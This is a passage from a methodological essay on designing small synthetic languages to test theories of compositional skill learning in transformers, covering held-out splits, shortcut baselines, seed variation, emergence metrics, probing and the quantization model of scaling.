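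How the language divides things into tokens can also affect the results. Allen-Zhu builds one of his tasks in two versions. Each item's name is one or two tokens from a vocabulary of 50 in the first version, and five to seven tokens from a vocabulary of four in the second. A finding that holds in only one version probably depends on the tokenization.

The program and the input must be random, or there would be nothing to generalise over, but randomness in the output is optional. If each output digit is replaced, with probability 0.1, by a digit drawn at random, the correct digit appears with probability 0.91 and each of the others with probability 0.01, and the floor on the loss rises from zero to 0.50 nats per digit. Noisy output is closer to natural text, which contains errors and free choices. But the excess loss becomes a small difference between two larger numbers, so measuring it precisely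 takes more test strings. A floor of zero is therefore more useful for a first experiment.

### Which combinations to hold out

Researchers can hold out combinations in several ways that test different abilities. *Shedding Light in Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis* (2025) describes five ways for a language of list functions. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) uses the same five with 2 million training tasks. Each of the five has a counterpart in the ten-operation language.

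| What is new in the test | List functions | Ten-operation version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Train on one to four lines, test on five | Train on up to three operations, test on four |
| Mixture of groups | Train within two groups of functions, test across them | Train on programs that only move digits or only change them, test on mixtures |
| Order of groups | Train with one group first, test with the other first | Train on moving before changing, test on the reverse |
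| An operation in company | Train a running calculation only on its own, test it in longer programs | The same with *running total* |
| A new use of an operation | Train the running calculation with minus and minimum, test it with plus, times and maximum | Train on *running total*, test on a running maximum |

Holding out programs by the sum rule is milder than any of these. *Compositionality decomposed* held out every string in which any of four pairs of operations were adjacent. The transformer's accuracy was 92 percent on ordinary test strings and 72 percent on strings with the held-out pairs, where it ranged from 53 percent for the worst pair to 80 percent for the two best. In the ten-operation language, holding out one pair of different adjacent operations removes 20 programs, so the researcher could replace the sum rule with about ten such pairs and still hold out about 200 programs.

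Every operation needs to occur in every position during training. If *sort* never came first, a failure on *sort, add one, rotate* could be due either to the new combination or to the new position. One experiment in *Compositional Capabilities* gave each of the five positions in a program its own four functions, and the training programs always used a function in its own position. The network learned to combine functions in their usual positions, but not elsewhere. Adding 100 programs with functions in unusual positions helped only partly.

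The training text must also contain some combinations of skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) used two mixtures of arithmetic problems in a first stage of training, and only one mixture included two-part chains. In a second stage, both models received rewards for solving chains of three to five parts. The model that had seen no chains in the first stage did not improve at all, although it could solve the parts. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier finding that such rewards can teach a model to combine skills it already has, so the question is open. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) offers a design that could help settle it. It removes every combination that contains a chosen skill from the second stage, then puts back either examples of the skill alone or examples of it in combination. Comparing the results shows whether the model lacked practice with the skill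 itself or with combining it.

### When a held-out program is not new

The sum rule has a serious flaw because it can hold out a program that computes the same function as one in the training set. *Reverse, reverse, sort* is held out because its sum is 1, but the two reversals cancel, so it does the same thing as *sort, sort, sort*, which is in the training set. Any two of *reverse*, *sort*, *rotate* and *swap* (repeats allowed), followed by *sort*, also sort the list, so 16 programs compute this function, and 15 of them are in the training set. A model that succeeds on the sixteenth has at most learned that this program sorts the list too.

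Other equivalences are harder to spot. *Complement, sort, complement*, which is also held out, puts the digits in descending order, just as *sort, sort, reverse* does in the training set. In *Compositional Capabilities*, one set of 3,125 programs contains only 1,365 different ones. Each of five places can hold one of four functions or be empty, and the position of the empty places doesn't matter, so the count is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024.

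Depth can mislead for the same reason. *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?* (Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the properties of an expression from the properties of what it describes. The paper uses regular expressions, short patterns that match sets of strings, and two patterns of very different complexity can match the same set. Similarly, the program *reverse, reverse, sort* takes three steps to do what *sort* does in one.

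Researchers have several defences. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, use a language of 21 string functions from which they removed operations that duplicate another or usually change nothing. They keep an example only if every function in it affects the final answer. They also put all reorderings of the same functions on the same side of the split, so a model can't benefit from seeing them in another order. The sum rule also keeps reorderings together, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. It doesn't help with *sort, sort, sort*, which contains different operations.

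The more general defence is to compare the programs' outputs. For *DeepCoder*, a system that searches for a program to fit given inputs and outputs, Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) discarded programs that had a shorter equivalent and made sure that each test program differed from every training program on at least one input. In the ten-operation language, a computer can run all 1,000 programs on all 10,000 inputs, 10 million runs in total, and remove from the test every held-out program that gives the same outputs as a training program.

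But requiring a held-out program to differ from each training program on only one input in 10,000 is a weak standard. A better measure is the largest share of inputs on which any single training program gives the same output as the held-out one. If that share is 90 percent, a model could score 90 percent on the held-out program by running that training program instead.

### Right answers without the skill

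Even a truly new program may produce output that a much simpler method can predict. The usual check is an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from how often each token followed the same *n* − 1 tokens in the training text. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) describes a simple version that finds earlier occurrences of the last *n* − 1 tokens and predicts the token that most often came next. If there are none, it repeats the search with one token fewer.

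In the ten-operation language, this method does better than one might expect. A held-out program never appears whole in the training data, so the model drops the first operation and votes among training strings with the same last two operations and the same input. For example, *swap, running total, reverse* passes the test for equivalence because no other program in the language computes the same function. But its first output digit is the sum of the whole input, which doesn't depend on the order of the digits. Of the eight training programs that end in *running total, reverse*, the three that begin with *reverse*, *sort* or *rotate* therefore all produce the correct first digit, and the vote usually gets it right even though the n-gram model has learned nothing about running totals.

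How well the vote works depends on the amount of data. There are a million combinations of two final operations and an input, so each occurs about once in a million training strings and eight times in the full set of 8 million. For every training size, the researcher should fit the n-gram model on the same strings as the transformer and compare the two digit by digit. The n-gram model may predict better than the neural network. Gupta and colleagues drew simple languages at random and asked large language models to continue patterns from a few examples, and the n-gram models did better.

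Short inputs allow a different kind of shortcut. On a list of two digits, *reverse*, *rotate* and *swap* do the same thing, so no amount of training on such lists could teach a model to tell them apart. On four digits they differ, but a model can still learn *reverse* as a fixed rule for copying the fourth digit to the first place, the third to the second, and so on. It could even store the sorted form of every four-digit list, because there are only 715 sorted forms, compared with 24,310 for lists of eight digits. Testing on longer lists therefore shows whether the model has learned anything more general. In *Skill Neologisms*, a model trained on digit sequences did well on lengths it had not seen, except when it had to reverse the sequence.

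The network may also fail on longer lists because it never learned what to do with positions beyond the eleventh token. To separate the two causes, the researcher can train some operations on lists of up to eight digits and others only on lists of four, then test the second group on lists of eight. The network will then have been trained on the later positions, so a failure is more likely to mean that it learned a shortcut. *Compositionality decomposed* used a similar control for longer programs. A transformer trained on programs with up to eight operations scored only 50 percent on programs with nine or more. It also did worse than a transformer trained on long programs when both were tested on programs with the same number of operations, so the length of the test programs alone could not explain the drop.

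Average accuracy can hide failures of this kind. Shin and colleagues trained a transformer to find the longest run of a repeated digit in strings of up to 83 digits. They made each training answer by joining two shorter strings and taking the longer of the two strings' longest runs, so no training answer came from a longer run that crossed the join. The model's overall accuracy was high, but it was close to zero on strings where a run crossing the join was three digits longer than any other.

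### When the language contains the theory

If the transformer passes all these checks and executes every new program correctly, the experiment shows that a transformer can learn a language made of separate operations. It provides no evidence that English has such a structure, because the researcher built the structure into the small language by giving each operation its own token and making the operations combine without side effects. A theory that language consists of separate skills, which a network learns one by one and then combines, would still need that evidence.

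The transformer could still have failed to learn it, which makes the experiment worth doing. In *Compositional Capabilities*, transformers learned to combine functions in a setting where LSTMs, an older type of network, did not. PCFG SET is an even better example, because its strings always follow the rules and a network seems to need recombination to do well on them. The large drop on missing pairs suggests that the transformer had partly learned something else. One explanation in *Compositionality decomposed* is that it treated common pairs of operations as single units. A researcher who looked only at the 92 percent score would have concluded that the network had learned the structure of the language.

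To find out whether an assumption matters, the researcher can vary it and keep everything else the same. Random mixing of skills is a good assumption to test, since skills in real text are probably correlated. The researcher can divide the ten operations into five that move or copy digits (*reverse*, *sort*, *rotate*, *swap*, *overwrite*) and five that calculate or compare (the rest). With probability *c*, all three operations in a program come from one group; otherwise, they are drawn freely from all ten. Each operation fills a tenth of the places at every value of *c*, but the share of programs that mix the groups falls from 75 percent at *c* = 0 to 15 percent at *c* = 0.8 and 1.5 percent at *c* = 0.98.

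A theory that relies on random mixing should predict what changes as *c* rises. In Arora and Goyal's argument, random mixing keeps errors from concentrating on a few skills. At *c* = 1 it does this only within each group, so the argument no longer rules out a network that is reliable at moving digits and poor at arithmetic. The researcher can measure how unevenly errors are spread across skills as *c* rises. If they become more uneven, random mixing was keeping them even, as the theory says. If they are spread just as evenly at *c* = 0.98 as at *c* = 0, something else keeps them even, and the agreement at *c* = 0 gives the theory little support.

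Nobody knows the right value of *c* for English, so testing the whole range is more useful than looking for a realistic value. A conclusion that holds from 0 to 0.98 is much more likely to apply to natural text than one that holds only near 0, though it still might not.

Another way to break the structure is to add exceptions. *Compositionality decomposed* adds examples that contradict the rules to the training text and tracks the network's answers to them as it trains. A network that has learned a rule will at first apply it to the exceptions too, much as children say "goed". In the ten-operation language, one exception could be that *sort* puts the digits in descending order when it comes after *triple*. A theory in which skills are fully separate can't account for this, so its predictions should get worse as exceptions become more common.

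A subtler kind of circularity arises when a researcher tries several languages and reports the one where the theory works. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by drawing at random from all the languages that a machine with three internal states can recognise. Some of these languages are trivial, such as those in which every string that ends in a certain letter is correct. The researcher should decide before training how to exclude them, for instance by dropping every language that an n-gram model already solves.

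### Allen-Zhu's criteria and the cost of realism

A language can pass all these checks and still be a poor guide to larger models. Allen-Zhu proposes four criteria for a good synthetic task:

1. The task should not be shallow. Small networks with few layers can copy a string or recall which item followed another, so such tasks reveal little about deep ones.
2. The model should have to solve it internally, without writing out its reasoning.
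3. It should not put much weight on inputs longer than those in training. Success on these depends too much on the seed and the order of the data.
4. It should require skills that matter in practice. Adding ten-digit numbers does not qualify, because a language model can leave that to a calculator.

In one of his own tasks, the model gets a list of links between items and must name the item *k* steps further along. It has to answer at once, and *k* varies so that training includes problems of intermediate depth.

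Allen-Zhu designed the criteria for comparing architectures, and they fit tests of learning theories less well. The ten-operation language meets the first only in part, since some three-step programs collapse into one step. The second is reasonable if the question is what one pass through the layers can do. For a theory about acquiring separate skills, it may be too strict, given how badly small transformers did without written steps. The third conflicts with the test on longer lists. But Allen-Zhu objects to ranking architectures by such results, and a researcher can still use longer lists to look for shortcuts, provided that runs with several seeds give similar results. The language clearly fails the fourth, because tripling digits modulo 10 has little practical use. That matters little for a claim about whether frequent skills come first, but more for a claim that a particular ability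 will appear in large models.

The fourth criterion favours realism, which can make results harder to interpret. *Compositionality decomposed* adjusted the probabilities of its grammar until the lengths and depths of its strings matched those of English sentences in a translation corpus. Long strings therefore became rare, as they are in English. Accuracy fell with length, and there were several possible reasons: long strings offer more chances for a mistake, they are more likely to contain a difficult operation, and the network had seen fewer of them. The separate experiment on longer programs showed that the lack of training examples was part of the cause. Using equal numbers of strings at every length would have ruled out that explanation from the start.

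Each realistic feature adds another possible explanation for a result, so it is safer to start with the plain language and add features one at a time. Features can also interact, as when rare operations occur mainly in long programs. Testing every combination of four features (power-law frequencies, correlated operations, noisy outputs and natural lengths) takes 16 languages, or 128 training runs with eight seeds per language.

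## Training the models and measuring what they have learned

Each of those 128 runs also needs training strings, a network size, an optimiser, a checkpoint schedule and a scoring method. A poor choice of any of these can hide an effect that a theory predicts or produce that effect when the theory is wrong.

### Fresh samples or a fixed set

A researcher who can generate strings can train the network on new ones at every step. Since almost every string is new to the network, the training loss also measures how well it predicts unseen strings. A small language eventually runs out of new strings. The ten-operation language has 8 million training strings, so a run of 100,000 steps with 256 strings per step draws each string about three times. Using lists of eight digits instead of four would raise the number of strings to 80 billion.

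The alternative is to fix a training set and go through it many times, which allows the network to memorise it. A training loss clearly below the entropy floor is a sure sign that it has done so. For the ten-operation language, the floor is 15.9 nats per string, which is the loss of a network that knows the rules perfectly. A network that has memorised 10,000 training strings can give each of them a probability of 1 in 10,000, which brings its training loss down to 9.2 nats.

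When trained on a fixed set of strings, a network sometimes fits them, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, distinguish it from abrupt learning, which is a sudden drop in the training loss itself. A theory in which a skill needs a fixed number of examples can't explain grokking, because the network masters the skill only after many more passes over examples it already predicts correctly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, note that large language models, by contrast, are usually still far from fitting their training text, but that a model may already fit some patterns, such as addition, while it is still learning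 the rest.

Fresh samples are therefore the better default for testing theories about language models. Repetition can also change how fast a network learns. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), which treats the appearance of a capability as a rare random event, uses each example only once. Dong notes that reusing batches can help a network get past the barrier that makes some bit puzzles slow to learn.

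### Model size, learning rate and checkpoints

Testing a theory about scale requires a grid of model sizes, and researchers should vary depth and width separately. Baherwani and colleagues used a bit puzzle with 16 random input bits and 16 output bits, where each output bit indicates whether three particular input bits contain an odd number of ones. A one-layer network solved it, but equally wide networks with 8 or 12 layers did not within 10,000 training steps. Their other task was a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells that changes step by step, with each cell's new colour depending on three neighbouring cells. When the network had to work out which of many rules applied, one layer was too few and extra layers helped. If researchers varied only depth, the results would suggest that scale hurts on the bit puzzle and helps on the automaton.

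A larger batch, meaning more strings per step, can also make learning look faster when measured in steps but slower when measured in tokens. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The number of training steps before they appear is roughly proportional to batch size to the power −0.47 and context length to the power −0.59. Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the number of steps by about 28 percent but raises the number of tokens by about 44 percent.

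The learning rate can have a similar effect. Dong found that once the training text contained enough relevant material for a capability to appear, a higher learning rate only made it appear sooner. If a researcher tunes the learning rate separately for two small languages, the difference in learning times may come from the tuning. It is safer to use the same settings for both languages and repeat the comparison at two or three learning rates. The times will change, but a ratio that a theory predicts should stay the same unless the theory makes it depend on the optimiser.

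A checkpoint halfway through a long run differs from the final checkpoint of a run half as long, because most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 of their models separately, each with a schedule that ended at that model's token count.

Theories usually predict ratios, such as twice the time for half the frequency, so the step number should grow by a constant ratio from one checkpoint to the next. Increasing it by 10 percent each time takes about 97 checkpoints between step 10 and step 100,000. Saving every 1,000 steps takes about as many, but everything the network learns in the first 1,000 steps appears to happen at once. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, had to use checkpoints 1,000 steps apart from a public model, OLMo-2 1B. A classifier could already tell sentences with morally loaded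 words from neutral ones at step 1,000, the first checkpoint after the start, so this could have become possible much earlier. Pythia, a family of public language models, has checkpoints at powers of two up to step 512 and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000.

Some runs end before a skill appears, and leaving them out makes learning look faster than it is. Dong treats the learning time in these runs as infinite when taking the median. To check this method, Dong repeated the affected experiments with twice as much training. The original medians were correct in all three cases that allowed a comparison, while medians over only the successful runs were 15 to 19 percent too low.

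### Runs that differ only in the seed

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. But the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success, so a researcher with one run per size could easily have reported a sudden jump. As model size increased, accuracy rose smoothly for some seeds and jumped for others, although the training data and settings were the same.

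An average over seeds can mislead, because an average accuracy of 50 percent may mean that every run is half right or that half the runs are entirely right. Researchers should plot every run and train enough of them to see both runs that learn the skill and runs that don't. If a quarter of all runs learn a skill, the chance that every run fails is 42 percent with three seeds and 10 percent with eight.

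Disagreement between seeds also varies from skill to skill. *From Parallels to Divergence* compares three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training conditions, using a learning score from 0 to 1. The gap between the best and worst seed averaged 0.061 and exceeded 0.160 in a tenth of the cases. The larger gaps were mostly on phenomena that the models had learned less well. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models with different seeds come to agree sooner and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. This complicates tests of whether networks learn frequent skills first, because rare skills matter most to the prediction and probably need the most seeds.

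### A score for each skill and each structure

The average loss is a poor measure of individual skills. Under the power-law frequencies discussed for the ten-operation language, only about 2 percent of programs contain the rarest operation, so a network that fails on all of them can still average 98 percent accuracy. Averages can also make sudden learning look gradual, or the reverse. In the bit puzzle, the total loss had long flat stretches and sharp drops, and Baherwani and colleagues could explain the drops only by plotting each output bit separately, which showed that the network had learned another bit at each drop.

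Researchers should also score different structures of the language separately, such as program tokens and output tokens, or brackets at different depths. For example, in one small language that Dong used, some tokens were the sum, modulo 64, of the *K* tokens before them. When two such tokens came in a row, the later one also equalled twice the earlier one minus the token *K* + 1 places back. This shortcut needs only two tokens, however large *K* is, so Dong separately scored the positions where it gives the wrong answer. For *K* = 2, the network did almost as well there as elsewhere, so it had learned the sum. For *K* = 3 and 4, its accuracy there was 6.0 and 1.5 percent, where chance is 1.6 percent. Dong then withdrew the results for *K* = 3 and above as measurements of how long the sum takes to learn.

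Even a full set of scores on ordinary test strings can fail to show that two networks have learned different rules. In one language, a random block of six letters occurs four times in a row. Two small networks were trained on it. The first had a single attention layer, modified to give each position information about the letter before it, and reached a test loss of 1.24 nats per letter. The second had two ordinary attention layers and reached 1.40. The lowest possible loss was between 0.7 and 0.8. Both networks were then given strings with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF, which never occur in the language. The two-layer network gave the first block a much higher probability of coming next, with a loss of 0.73 if it did and 6.42 if the second block came instead. The one-layer network slightly favored the second block, with a loss of 0.73 if it came next and 0.99 if the first block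 did.

### Jumps that come from the metric

The best-known dispute about measurement concerns sudden jumps in ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that one cannot predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). Many jumps disappeared when they plotted a continuous score instead of an all-or-nothing one.

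As with the ten-token answers discussed earlier, the accuracy on a whole program is the product of the accuracies on its operations if errors are independent:

| Accuracy per operation | Three operations | Five operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 0.70 | 0.343 | 0.168 |
| 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.590 |
| 0.97 | 0.913 | 0.859 |

Researchers should compare every jump in accuracy on longer programs with the product of the accuracies on the individual operations. If the measured accuracy follows this product, the network has only become better at each operation. If accuracy is 0.97 on single operations but 0.10 on three-operation programs, the network has not yet learned to combine operations, and a later rise to about 0.91 (0.97³) would be evidence that it had.

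The product should use the accuracies of the operations actually in the program, because 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.60 is 0.56, while the cube of their average is 0.61. Errors in different operations may also fall on the same inputs. If three operations each have an accuracy of 1.0 on half the lists and 0.8 on the other half, their average accuracy is 0.9, but together they succeed 75.6 percent of the time instead of 72.9. Some errors also leave the answer unchanged, such as a wrong *swap* before *sort*. A small excess over the product is therefore no evidence of a special ability to compose.

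Pooling easy and hard tasks can also create an apparent threshold, as Zhao points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Zhao recommends scoring tasks of different difficulty separately and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

Some thresholds remain even with continuous metrics, however. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights and tested them on 12 tasks. On four of the tasks, including a set of multiple-choice exam questions called MMLU, performance stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, the probability that models gave to the correct answer also began to improve only at about that loss. Performance then rose gradually, so this is evidence of a delayed start more than of a sudden jump.

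Baherwani and colleagues report that the probability of the correct token jumps between neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is continuous, but it depends exponentially on the loss, so it can seem to jump even when the loss falls steadily. For example, if the loss on a token falls from 6.9 to 4.6, 2.3 and 0 nats, its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The bit puzzle is better evidence because the loss itself dropped suddenly.

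Zhao, Qin and colleagues scored each addition problem by the highest loss on any token of the answer, a measure that has no threshold. The runs still fell into two groups. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures of a model's text, including word length and vocabulary, change suddenly at the same point in training. Schaeffer and his co-authors were probably right about many published jumps, but the choice of metric cannot explain all of them. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion. In a small language, the excess loss on each skill is the safest measure, because it has no threshold and the researcher knows what value it should reach.

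### Probes and interventions

Output scores don't show how a network produces its output. When a network runs *sort, add one, reverse* on 4 1 7 2, it may or may not compute the sorted list 1 2 4 7 along the way. To investigate, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the digits of the intermediate list from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on programs outside its training set, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form.

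This doesn't show that the network uses the information. The list after *swap* contains the input digits in new places, so a probe trained only on programs that begin with *swap* can read the list from a copy of the input, even if the network never swaps anything. Probes therefore need to be compared with a baseline that uses only the input. Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of sentences whose moral difference depends on context, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. A classifier that ignored word order still got 63 percent right. To show that the model encoded more than single words, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth, which contained almost none of the words that indicated the answer in the other three.

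Probe accuracy also stops being informative early in training. On the simpler moral sentences, it reached about 95 percent by step 4,000 and hardly changed between then and step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added noise to the activations and measured how much the probe could tolerate. Noise tolerance continued to change, but much of the difference between layers arose simply because activations were about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, so the same noise disturbed them less. After correction for size, late layers tolerated about twice as much noise as early ones, rather than 7 to 15 times.

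Researchers test whether a network uses some information by changing its activations and observing the output. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For example, they might replace the activations that seem to hold 1 2 4 7 with those from a run where the intermediate list was 0 3 5 8. If the network uses these activations, it should now add one to 0 3 5 8 and reverse it. If the output stays the same, the network either ignores the information the probe found or also stores it elsewhere.

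Small languages are useful for testing such tools because the researcher knows what the network has to track. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) examined sparse autoencoders in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something meaningful. Menon and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a fragment of English, and over 99 percent of the strings the transformers generated were valid.

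The autoencoders found features that matched the grammar well. One was active when exactly one more expression was needed to complete a string, and another was active on adjectives. But changing these features had no visible effect. In four test strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the transformer produced exactly the number needed whether the researchers set the counting feature to zero or to either extreme. A feature can therefore match a known rule almost perfectly and still give no control over the model's behaviour. The transformer may still have used counting, since other features may have carried the same count.

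The results also depended heavily on technical settings. When Menon and colleagues replaced the transformer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the share of valid arithmetic expressions ranged from 99.9 percent to zero, depending on how they normalised the activations. With a model trained on web text, nobody could check the features against a known grammar, and a researcher might easily trust the wrong setting. They then added a training term that rewards features for affecting the output. This often produced features that did, but they present it only as a proof of concept.

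### Fitting exponents and collapsing curves

Many theories predict a power law, *t* = *a* × *f*^(−*b*), where *f* is the frequency of a skill and *t* is the step at which the network has learned it. Taking logarithms gives log *t* = log *a* − *b* log *f*, a straight line with slope −*b*. The accuracy of the fit depends largely on the range of frequencies. If one of two learning times is 15 percent too high, the exponent is off by 0.20 when the frequencies differ by a factor of two, but only by 0.03 when they differ by a factor of 100.

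A delay common to all skills also distorts the slope. Suppose one skill appears ten times as often as another, so they need 1,000 and 10,000 steps of practice, but the network can't start learning either until step 1,000. The measured times are then 2,000 and 11,000 steps, and the fitted exponent is 0.74 instead of 1. A good fit also doesn't show which formula is right. When Dong compared learning times for capabilities with two, three and four parts, an exponential curve, a power law and a straight line each explained about 98 percent of the variation.

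Data collapse tests the whole learning curve. The researcher divides each skill's excess loss by its starting value, multiplies the training step by *f*^*b* with the predicted *b*, and plots all the curves together. With frequencies proportional to 1/rank², the most common operation occurs 100 times as often as the tenth. A theory with *b* = 1 predicts that the tenth operation's curve, compressed by a factor of 100, will lie on top of the first one's. The researcher can measure the horizontal gaps between the curves where 90, 50 and 10 percent of the excess loss remains, and compare them with the gaps between seeds. Collapse can fail even if the halfway points line up. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta's exponent for vocabulary size is larger near the end of learning than at the halfway point, so the curves change shape and no single rescaling can make them coincide.

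In larger models, Du and colleagues found something similar to data collapse. When they plotted task performance against training loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. This is a weaker test because they put a different measurement on the horizontal axis instead of rescaling the original one by a factor a theory had predicted.

A researcher who chooses the exponent after seeing the curves can nearly always find a value that brings them closer together. An exponent fixed before the run can turn out wrong, so its success is stronger evidence. Dong measured the effects of several training choices one at a time, then fixed the constants and predicted the learning time for three new combinations. The errors were 1.3, 8.4 and 112 percent. The large error occurred where the text contained barely enough relevant material for the capability to appear. The paper's abstract mentions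 only errors of 1 to 8 percent. Another prediction, about how quickly attention heads become committed to other tasks, was off by a factor of about 1,500, and Dong withdrew it. Both failures would have been harder to see if Dong had refitted the constants after each experiment.

### Chance in timing

Even a theory with the right exponent may predict only the average learning time. Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. They recorded the training step at which the correct next token first became a model's top prediction, for example when it had to finish repeating a string. This step varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

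They traced the jumps to attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each attention head reads from. They took the first checkpoint that could do a task and copied its attention patterns into the checkpoint just before it, which could not. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the difference, so the earlier network could already use the right patterns and mainly lacked the patterns themselves. However, the two checkpoints are usually only 1,000 steps apart, and the researchers tested the heads on the same example they had used to choose them. The sets of important heads for different examples of the same task overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with 5 percent for random sets.

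The bit puzzle gave cleaner evidence because the right attention pattern is known. With eight relevant bits out of 16, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the relevant bits, it solved the puzzle in under 1,000 steps. Networks trained from different seeds also learned the output bits in different orders. The paper attributes the delays to sparse patterns, in which an attention head must find a few relevant positions among many, but the puzzles were hardest when about half the bits mattered. Sequence length had a clearer effect. On the cellular automaton, the network made no progress within 10,000 steps on rows of 512 cells, although the rule was no more complicated than for short rows.

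Dong disputes the conclusion that timing is random. An induction head relies on another head that attends to the previous token, and this simpler head appears first. In five Pythia models, the induction head appeared at about 1.241 times the training step at which the simpler head had appeared. Dong then used the same ratio to predict when the induction head would appear in six other Pythia models. All six predictions were within 25 percent of the measured time, with a median error of 5 percent. In OLMo-1B, which is from a different model family, the ratio was 1.244.

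These results are less impressive than "six of six" suggests. With a ratio of 1.241, about four fifths of the wait for the induction head is over when the simpler head appears. Predicting that the induction head would appear at that moment would be only 19 percent too early and would also pass the 25 percent test, so the median error of 5 percent is more meaningful. Five of the six models were also variants of Pythia trained on a version of the same data with duplicates removed. All six were public models that others had already trained, and the prediction was prospective only in that Dong fixed the ratio before measuring them. A harder test, which used the simpler head's attention score at step 512, before any induction head had appeared, gave a median error of 12.8 percent, again with all six inside the limit.

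The two papers also measure different things. Baherwani and colleagues measure how much the timing varies between runs that differ only in the seed. Dong measures how long one head takes to appear after another within a run, which could be regular even if the first head appears at a random time. Induction heads are a poor test of the disagreement because their timing varies little. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, the standard deviation over three seeds was about 2 to 16 percent, depending on the batch size and context length. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports only small differences in the timing of training stages across four seeds. To refute the claim of randomness, Dong would need to predict the timing of a capability that emerges at widely different times across seeds. No other group appears to have replicated either Dong's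 ratio or the patching result.

Dong's experiments on small languages support a large role for chance in when models learn the hardest tasks. With 60 seeds per setting, learning times on easy tasks varied by only about 7 percent. On the hardest tasks, they roughly followed an exponential distribution after a minimum delay, so once that delay had passed, the time a model had already trained did not help predict how much longer it would take.

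This affects how many runs a test needs. If learning times vary by 7 percent, eight seeds give an average with a standard error of about 2.5 percent, ample for testing whether a skill that appears half as often takes twice as long to learn. If the times are exponential with a negligible minimum delay, eight seeds leave a standard error of 35 percent on each average, and a true doubling could easily look like no change. With 50 seeds for each frequency, the error falls to 14 percent, and a doubling would be clear.

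## Tests of whether skills are learned one at a time, most frequent first

The prediction that a skill appearing half as often takes twice as long to learn comes from the quantization model. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed it to explain why the average loss of language models falls smoothly with scale although individual abilities often appear suddenly. They make three hypotheses:

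1. Predicting text requires a list of separate skills, each of which a network has either learned or not.
2. Some skills lower the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies of the skills follow a power law: the probability that an example calls for skill number *i* is proportional to *i*^(−(*a*+1)), where *a* is a positive number.

They call the skills quanta, after the packets of energy that Max Planck assumed in 1900. If the hypotheses hold, a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps.

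### From frequencies to a learning curve

The derivation also assumes that each example requires exactly one skill and that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that require it, so the most useful skills are the most frequent ones. Finally, it assumes that a network learns a skill if the training set contains at least τ examples of it.

A training set of *D* examples contains about *D* × *p*(*i*) examples of skill *i*, where *p*(*i*) is the skill's probability. The rarest skill the network learns, number *n*, is the one with just τ examples, so *D* × *n*^(−(*a*+1)) is a constant. Solving for *n* gives

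*n* ∝ *D*^(1/(*a*+1))

The excess loss is proportional to the share of examples that require a skill the network lacks. This share is proportional to the sum of *i*^(−(*a*+1)) over all *i* above *n*, which is close to the integral of *x*^(−(*a*+1)) from *n* to infinity, *n*^(−*a*)/*a*. The excess loss therefore falls as *n*^(−*a*), or as *D*^(−*a*/(*a*+1)).

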